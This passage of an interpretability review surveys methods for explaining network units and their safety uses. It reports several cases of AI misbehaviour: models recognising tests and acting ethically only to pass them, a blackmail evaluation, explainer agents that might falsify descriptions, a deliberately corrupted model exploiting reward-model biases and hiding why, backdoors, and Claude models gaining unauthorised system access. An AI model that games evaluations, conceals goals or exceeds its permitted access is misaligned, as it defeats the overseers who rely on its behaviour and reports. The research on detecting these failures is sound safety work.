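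The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They went wrong more often when testing those hypotheses, by making incomplete plans, writing faulty code or leaving hypotheses unresolved. Newer models will probably write more reliable code, but designing a test that could refute an explanation is harder, for people as well as models.

Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit that Llama 3 8B, an ordinary model, uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight of its ten components correctly. GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly.

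### When the explainer is a model

An interpretability agent may have learned the answer before it runs any experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared an agent's explanations with published human ones for six circuit-analysis tasks. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, made about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones. But a simpler system, in which the same model read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments, did about as well.

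Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published circuits, and it could guess others from superficial clues. An agent's agreement with published explanations is therefore weak evidence that it can explain circuits nobody has studied, such as those in a new large model.

The published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published answer. The researchers propose an additional test that needs no human answers and checks whether components with similar descriptions can replace each other in the model.

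Models often grade the explanations too, and they tend to favour their own output. Khan and colleagues reduced this bias by using two judge models from different companies and keeping the lower score. The resulting scores agreed well with human ratings. Two models can still make the same mistake. If both tend to link Colorado with tornadoes, one will propose a single label for a unit that responds to the two topics, and the other will accept it.

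More seriously, an explainer might give false descriptions on purpose, for example to hide something about a model similar to itself. These benchmarks can't measure that risk, because they only test how well an agent does when it is trying to help. People can repeat an agent's experiments without trusting it, since an ablation has the same effect whoever suggested it, but with 33 million units they could repeat only a small sample. A random sample of 300 descriptions would have about a 95% chance of including a wrong one if 1% of all the descriptions were wrong, but it would almost certainly miss them all if the agent had falsified only ten.

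## Do the methods work on networks trained in other ways?

What a network learns depends largely on its objective and training data, since gradient descent mostly produces what helps to lower the error. Nearly all of Microscope's vision models were classifiers trained on photographs that people had labelled, so it isn't surprising if some of their units match the human categories used as labels.

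Different features are useful for different tasks, and some of them might mean nothing to a person. Given a photograph of a footballer in a stadium, a network that names scenes only has to detect the grass and the rows of seats, while one that matches photographs with captions may need to recognise the player. A network that plays a football video game has to track the ball but can ignore names and faces.

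### A network that plays CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, a network takes actions, and training makes the actions that lead to rewards more likely. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid enemies, lava and circular saws to reach a coin. A program generates each level at random. The network has five convolutional layers and no memory, and takes one small image at a time as input. It outputs a probability for each of nine actions and a "value", roughly an estimate of the chance of reaching the coin. After about 2 billion steps of training, it failed about one level in 200.

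To find out what the network detects, the researchers calculated how much each activation in the third layer contributes to the value. They used integrated gradients, which average the gradient while all the activations rise together from zero to their actual levels. For a single activation *a* and value *V*, the contribution is

*a* × ∫₀¹ *V*′(α*a*) dα

Suppose the activation *a* is 2, and the value increases one-for-one with *a* until *a* reaches 1, then stays flat. The gradient at 2 is zero, so using it alone would give a contribution of zero. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is ½, which gives the correct contribution of 2 × ½ = 1.

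The researchers then used non-negative matrix factorisation to summarise these contributions as a few directions. Some of the directions responded to coins, saws or enemies moving left, and most lay close to the axis of a single unit. The directions helped to explain odd changes in the value. In one frame it rose from 95% to 98% because a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. In another it fell from 94% to 85% because the player's own character, crouching against a mottled background, resembled a saw.

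As a test, the researchers edited the weights so that the next layer could no longer receive one of these directions. If *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edit has the same effect as replacing the activations *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded the causes of failure:

| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
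|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without saw direction | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without left-moving enemy direction | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly caused the expected failure, which is good causal evidence for the labels. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the extra collisions with right-moving ones. But when the researchers made the saws invisible, the original network hit them in 32.2% of levels. Removing the saw direction caused only about two-fifths as many extra failures, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws.

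Feature visualization failed almost completely. Beyond the first layer, it produced featureless clouds of colour, even after the researchers changed the random shifts, penalised extreme colours and retrained the network with randomly generated characters and objects. They suspect the network identifies objects from small arrangements of pixels. Such shortcuts work in the game, which has few things to tell apart, but behave unpredictably on the much wider range of images an optimiser can produce. Dataset examples worked much better.

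CoinRun also has an unusual source of polysemanticity. The game shows the character's speed in the top left corner of each image, and the direction that responds to coins also responds to a white square there, which means "moving right at full speed". Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so position distinguishes the two meanings. Hilton and colleagues therefore looked for the strongest example at each position instead of the strongest overall.

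### Variety in the training data

Only the third layer was easy to interpret. It detects objects, and CoinRun randomises how objects are arranged. The game has few visual patterns for earlier layers to learn and few rules for later ones. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to form at a level of abstraction if and only if the training data are varied enough at that level. With little variety, a network can memorise its training data instead of learning general features.

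They tested this by training networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each number. Two researchers then rated how readable eight features of each network were. The table gives averages over both networks and, for readability, both raters:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
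| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so the difference was not visible in their training performance. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each level lasted.

The trend is large, but the ratings are noisy. With 100 training levels, they ranged from 4% to 52.5%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, performance on new levels improved by 11 percentage points but readability didn't improve, so readability doesn't simply follow performance on new levels.

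Variety can't be enough, because a feature also has to be useful for the task. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward instead of playing the game. They had low error on test data but represented the relevant features poorly and predicted badly in unfamiliar situations. One network predicted a reward of 9.8 for a scene edited to move the character and coin to the left. After 128 steps of optimising the picture, the prediction was 1,217 and random-looking pixels covered nearly the whole picture. The usual tools showed that something was wrong, but didn't make clear what the networks were computing.

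### Chess without human games

People designed the objects in CoinRun and can name them. AlphaZero, a system from DeepMind, is a harder test because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its network estimates who will win and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether the network represents concepts that human players use. They took many of these from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written formula for evaluating positions, and wrote 116 more themselves. For each concept, layer and stage of training, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. If *c* is the concept's value in a position and *z* is the vector of activations, the probe for a numerical concept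 minimises

average of (*w* · *z* + *b* − *c*)² + λ(Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ| + |*b*|)

The second term keeps most of the probe's weights at or near zero, so the probe relies on a small share of the layer's 16,384 activations.

After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe on the tenth layer could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and they were more accurate in later layers. Many concepts became much easier to extract around step 32,000, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. The pattern was very similar in a second training run.

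Some concepts were easiest to extract from an early layer and much harder to extract from later ones, perhaps because the network had finished using them. Others, often concerning pawns, were hard to extract from any layer. The penalty may partly explain this, since extracting information spread over many squares takes many weights.

The researchers looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish uses its search to work out such exchanges, so its scoring formula can ignore the capture, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take it into account.

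This is strong evidence that a network can represent human concepts without human examples or labels. Like other results from probes alone, it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose moves. The result also fits the diversity hypothesis, since self-play produces a huge variety of positions, but McGrath and colleagues didn't test the hypothesis.

### Concepts that grandmasters didn't know

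A list of human concepts can't reveal what AlphaZero knows and people don't. To look for such knowledge, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, compared the moves AlphaZero planned with worse alternatives it had considered. They looked for a direction *v* with few nonzero entries that separates the two:

minimise Σᵢ |*v*ᵢ|, subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

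Here *z*⁺ₜ is the network's activation vector after *t* moves of the chosen plan, and *z*⁻ₜ is the vector after *t* moves of the alternative.

Many such directions could be meaningless, so the researchers applied two filters. For the first, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about one in 57 of the original candidates.

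Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

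In one example, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

All four improved, but the study was small, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts. Schut and colleagues did include such a comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and it learned more from the relevant positions than from unrelated ones.

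The study is still encouraging evidence that people can grasp concepts used by superhuman networks. But the concepts had no names, and the grandmasters learned them from examples. A less skilled player looking through a catalogue of units might see only unrelated chess positions.

### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP learned from images and captions on the internet. For a batch of pairs, let *s*ᵢⱼ be the scaled similarity between image *i* and caption *j*. Training minimises

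−log(e^(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ᵢⱼ))

for each image, and does the same for each caption. This rewards the network for telling the right caption from all the others, which often takes cultural knowledge as well as object recognition.

The way a network is trained affects what its individual units respond to. Unit 483 in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not to drawn faces or text, while CLIP has units that respond to a particular person or subject in photographs, drawings and writing. Goh and Olah also describe CLIP units for emotions, regions, art styles and holidays. One unit for yellow also responds to the written words "banana" and "lemon". Of 50 units sampled from CLIP's last convolutional layer, the researchers judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and they couldn't interpret the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of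 interpretable units could be from 64% to 88%.

Some of the polysemantic units had meanings that seemed related. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The researchers suggested in 2021 that such meanings might overlap in one superficial respect and then spread in different directions. This is close to Cammarata's later idea of recursive generalization.

A unit's strong and moderate activations can also have different causes. The researchers labelled more than 400 images for a unit that responds most to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and similar signs of a place, while moderate ones came mostly from people's ethnicity. Looking only at the top images would have missed the link to ethnicity, which matters more when checking the model for bias.

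Because so many units responded to writing, the researchers predicted that written labels could mislead CLIP. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes the best-known example, an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod", which CLIP classified as an iPod. In an automated version, the researchers printed a word eight times over a photograph. With "pizza" printed over a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP's top answer changed from "chihuahua", at 17.5%, to "pizza", at 83.7%. For a meerkat covered in the word "iPod", the top answer was "iPod", at 95.5%.

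These examples confirm a prediction about behaviour that came from studying units, and a test using only ordinary photographs could easily have missed the weakness. They don't show that CLIP fails to detect the apple or the dog, because the test allows only one class and "iPod" is a reasonable caption for a picture of the word.

### Image generators and reasoning models

Image generators also contain interpretable parts. The network in which researchers switched off twenty units to remove trees was trained only to make pictures that a second network couldn't distinguish from photographs. The sparse-autoencoder feature for diagonal compositions came from a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images. It makes sense that such a feature turned up in a generator, which has to place everything in the picture, whereas a classifier can often ignore composition. Generators also make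 labels easier to check, because the effect of an intervention is visible in the picture.

Many recent language models are trained with reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. They attempt problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Qwen3-32B was trained this way, so Cammarata's preliminary audit suggests that most poles can be readable after such training. But the 90% figure describes only the finished model. To find out what reinforcement learning changed, researchers would need to compare the text that activates each unit and the words the unit promotes before and after that training.

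A reasoning model may also write thousands of tokens before it answers. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 active units per token by inneratom-ai's measure. At that rate, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would involve about 1.4 billion activations. Explaining only the final token could also miss the decisive mistake, which may have come thousands of tokens earlier.

### Do the same units form again?

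A catalogue is more useful if its entries also apply to other networks, as *Zoom In* suggested in its claim of universality. The simplest test changes nothing but the random seed, which sets the starting weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) did this for GPT-2 by checking whether individual units in separately trained copies were active on the same text. Each unit's score was the average over the other copies of

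(highest correlation with any unit) − (highest correlation with any randomly rotated unit)

The second term corrects for matches that any set of directions would produce. Only about 1–5% of units counted as universal. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which studies when universal units appear during training, notes that they tend to have interpretable meanings.

GPT-2 Medium had a smaller share of universal units than GPT-2 Small, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the correction, which subtracts a unit's best rotated match from its best match, could explain the difference. Suppose a unit's best match is 0.8 in both models, but its best rotated match is 0.2 in Small and 0.35 in Medium. Its scores are then 0.6 and 0.45, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it counts as universal only in Small.

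Learned dictionaries agree more often, sharing 30–42% of their entries in Paulo and Belrose's comparison, although the measures differ. Broader structure is even more consistent. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how attention heads respond to different patterns of text in four models trained from different seeds, and found the same large-scale arrangement in all four, with some unexplained differences in detail.

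The evidence is less precise for networks with different architectures or training objectives. Researchers have found curve detectors in several kinds of image network, including vision transformers. Goh and Olah examined an early version of CLIP that learned to predict captions word by word instead of matching them with images. They thought its features were "pretty similar", but did not measure how many matched. Donald Trump was the only person they found to have his own unit in every version of CLIP they examined, which probably reflects how often he appeared in data collected in 2019.

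Universality therefore seems to hold for many broad features but not for most individual units. Tests that require close one-to-one matches may understate it. Even so, researchers can use a list of one network's units as a guide to what to look for in another, but they still need to catalogue the second network's units.

### Training a network to be readable

Since training affects how readable a network's units are, developers can try to make them more readable. Hilton and colleagues gave their CoinRun network five convolutional layers instead of the usual twelve, which concentrated the object features in one layer. Cammarata modernised the architecture of InceptionV1, which also made its units easier to read.

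OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers go much further, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training begins with an ordinary dense network. After every step, a program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and it gradually lowers the number it keeps. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many units.

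The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, a program learned which parts it could fix at their average activations while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the parts in the remaining circuits badly damaged performance.

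The whole circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit in the first MLP layer is active for any opening quotation mark. Another distinguishes the two types by its sign, positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

A circuit for closing nested lists led to a more surprising prediction, that the model would treat long nested lists as flat. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If the threshold were 0.1, two opening brackets among 10 tokens would exceed it with an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens would average only 0.05. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.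 An extra opening bracket in a comment could also make the model treat a flat list as nested.

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding units while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. In harder tasks, concepts still spread over several units.

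They therefore also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with small networks called bridges to translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Training a bridged model on a narrow but important set of tasks might be feasible even when explaining the whole dense model isn't.

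*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. A weight in a dense model can play a different role in each of many circuits, so labelling the weights would first require a better way of dividing them up, such as parameter decomposition.

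## What has looking inside networks done for safety?

Behavioural tests of a language model cover only what it writes, so a model that recognises a test can pass it and still behave badly elsewhere. Researchers hope that examining a model's activations will reveal problems that don't show in its behaviour. Barez and colleagues find it unclear whether current interpretability methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

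Anthropic met this problem in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on the company's existing alignment tests, which look for harmful or deceptive behaviour. Nanda and colleagues recount that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a pair of prompts that differed in whether they suggested a test, and used the difference between the resulting activations as a steering vector *v*. They then subtracted it from the residual stream while the model took the tests:

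*h* ← *h* − α*v*

The rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The researchers needed only a direction that affected the model's recognition of tests, not an explanation of how it recognised them. The main doubt about such results is that subtracting a vector can disturb a model in other ways, so some of the 8% could be a side effect.

### Turning activations into text

Lindsey's team could build that vector because they already suspected what the model was doing. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't require a suspicion. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes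 a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to output the original vector. Training minimises

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser can't, because its output is words, so it learns by reinforcement, with good reconstructions as the reward.

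The researchers measured success as the share of variation that the reconstructions explain. If always guessing the average activation gives a squared error of 0.50 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 70%. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 60–80%.

This objective does not require readable descriptions, so the two models could have developed a private code. Some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, then penalised drastic changes. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their points. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

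To produce the summaries, the researchers asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text, which they acknowledge introduces unknown biases. A description may read like a train of thought partly because of those instructions.

Descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, reports that the descriptions became more informative during training. The gains were sometimes small. On one classification task, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The rate of false claims stayed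 about the same during training.

### Did Claude Opus 4.6 recognise its tests?

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. One test measures whether the model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

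Nobody can directly observe whether the model classified the situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed when they should. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a separate grader model look for direct references to a test. A single reference was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader model on 97% of them.

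They made three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** Adding a vector for "this is a test" raised the share of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations where they tried it, and subtracting the vector lowered it.
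- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations, for example by turning an exam question about a compound into a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. The share fell or stayed the same in every case, though several differences were within the noise.

The steering result is the cleanest but the least surprising, since steering alters the same activations that the verbaliser reads. It shows that the verbaliser can detect this information when someone has put it there. The comparison with real use is better evidence of what happens naturally, but exam questions have a recognisable format, and the verbaliser might infer a test from it when the original model hadn't. The realistic prompts address this problem best because they keep the task the same, but they had the weakest effects.

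Together, these results are reasonable evidence that the method detects unspoken recognition of tests, but they don't show how common that recognition is. One description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so even rare errors can inflate the count. If the verbaliser wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The researchers recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions.

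### Tracing a problem to its cause

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found some. This is stronger evidence than the test-awareness results, because the researchers could confirm the explanation without relying on activations.

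They also had an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately corrupted. That model had learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. The agent had to find the common cause of these behaviors.

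Agents with an NLA could do this even without access to the training data. An SAE didn't reliably help, because it had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. But the NLA started as a copy of the corrupted model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented documents. The NLA also didn't help agents find many more of the biases. When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, a plain search for "reward model" found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. An NLA therefore seems most useful to auditors who can run a model but can't see its training data.

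The computation required also limits the use of NLAs. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, after the preliminary training on summaries. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million. The researchers consider this impractical at around that transcript length, and agents often produce longer transcripts.

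### Units as detectors and controls

Single units take much less work to obtain, since they come with the model. Shone and Dunlap tested whether these units are useful for safety work in models with public weights. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the units, using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and the words that the J-lens associates with their output.

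One can use a unit as a detector by flagging text where its activation is high. Such detectors generally found harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore a reasonable first choice for a kind of harm until someone has collected examples of it, after which a trained classifier is the better choice.

Steering with a unit means adding its output vector *w* to the residual stream, whether or not the unit is active. This changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did. That result is modest, because plain instructions are a strong alternative to trained steering methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma 2 models and found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Steering is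 more useful where an instruction would defeat the purpose. For example, telling a model that it isn't being tested could easily make it suspect a test.

Units have an advantage for studying fine-tuning because the fine-tuned model has the same units as the original, so researchers can compare the two one unit at a time. Shone and Dunlap did this for models that others had deliberately given one of three faults. Some had backdoors, which are hidden triggers that set off a behaviour. Some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The rest had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output, which is called subliminal learning. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions that the units already had, and comparing units helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

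The comparison also exposed a weakness in "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers usually judge it by whether the model now does badly on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor triggered by the forbidden subject. Such a model would pass this test but still contain the facts, which someone might be able to recover. This is close to the original hope for interpretability, although the evidence comes from one subject and a limited set of methods.

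### Two teams change direction

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it was turning to "pragmatic" interpretability. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and picks a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem in a current model. One example is making Sonnet 4.5 less likely to recognize that it is being tested. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail.

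One reason was that models had become more interesting to study, since they now recognise when they are being tested and sometimes deceive. Another was disappointment with SAEs, which the team had worked on for much of 2024. It spent six months judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from few features, but learned little about whether they could make activations interpretable in general. Practical tests were far more informative, such as detecting harmful requests, where a simple probe did better than SAEs.

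Nanda and colleagues also list obstacles to reverse-engineering a whole network: superposition, persistent errors in learned dictionaries, and models that compensate when a researcher disables a part. Agents present another obstacle because their behaviour depends on long chains of reasoning and tool use. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives special weight to the possibility that AI will match people across most tasks within two to five years. It still considers full reverse-engineering "one bet among several", and would judge it by the same practical results as any other approach.

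A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

The reasons Lindsey puts first have more to do with need than with disappointment. Developers catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of models' reasoning stays internal, monitors will have to read activations.

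Real incidents have added to the demand. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were in security evaluations without their usual safeguards, and a misconfigured environment had given them internet access. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests. Explaining such incidents often requires knowing what the model represented when it acted, which its written output may not reveal.

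### The case for aiming higher

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". Many researchers still pursue it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers worked on reverse engineering, compared with 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability.

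Cammarata has the most direct answer to DeepMind's pessimism. If superposition was a misdiagnosis, researchers can study a network's own units and avoid the errors of learned dictionaries. But models would still compensate for disabled parts, and agents' transcripts would be just as long.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises how pragmatic work is judged. Interpretability takes more resources than black-box methods, so if both are judged by their performance on the same tasks, the projects that survive will be those that beat a benchmark rather than those that explain the most. According to the essay, NLAs fall short on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the verbaliser may describe thoughts that aren't in the activation.

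The worry about incentives is reasonable, especially for research that takes many years. In 2021, Olah hoped that reading a network would reveal problems nobody had anticipated, and it is hard to design a proxy task for those. But Nanda and colleagues count any prediction that could fail as a proxy task, including predictions about mechanisms. The objection to NLAs also seems too strong. In the case of the Russian replies, the descriptions led researchers to a cause that nobody had thought to look for, which they could then confirm.

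### Assessors inside OpenAI

Nearly all of this work on commercial models comes from the companies that make them, since outsiders can't normally see the activations. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four outside groups: Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

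The terms of access matter as much as the access itself. A favourable report covers only what the assessor examined within the agreed scope, and readers can't judge how important a redacted passage was. The Information reported that Goodfire had held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, which creates a possible conflict of interest. The right to publish independently reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

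### How much assurance can it give?

Simple methods often match elaborate ones. The best tool for Sonnet 4.5 was a vector from one pair of prompts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a probe or a follow-up question might also detect that a model recognised a test. They prefer their method to a follow-up question because the model could work out the answer afresh when asked, and a deceptive model might lie. Neither objection applies to probes, which also read activations. The success of probes is therefore an argument against computationally demanding interpretability tools, but not against looking inside networks. Probes need little enough computation to run all the time, so they suit known problems, and auditors can keep slower methods for unexpected ones.

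Partial understanding of a network can be misleading. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of safety training in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. According to an earlier explanation, DPO reduces toxic language by making a few "toxic" units less active. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in four language models and found that those units accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect. The rest came from shifts spread across most of the MLP units. The toxic units do become less active, so someone who monitored only those units would see the expected change and miss at least three-quarters of the effect.

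An audit that finds nothing is the hardest result to interpret. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than Opus 4.6 expressed it in writing. The method sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, but even tokens next to an explicit statement of the suspicion showed no sign of it. The result also depends on the layer. In the corrupted Haiku model, an NLA trained just before the middle layer revealed the idea of exploiting a reward model, while one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

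A clean result is more reassuring if the method finds most of the problems that exist. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a hidden goal, and an audit finds it in seven of those ten and never raises a false alarm. Of the 93 models that pass, three still have a hidden goal, or about 3%. If the audit finds only two of the ten, 98 models pass and eight of them have a hidden goal, or about 8%, which is hardly better than the 10% with no audit.

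Researchers can measure the detection rate on models they have corrupted themselves, but a goal that developed by accident may be harder to find, and the model might conceal it better. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.
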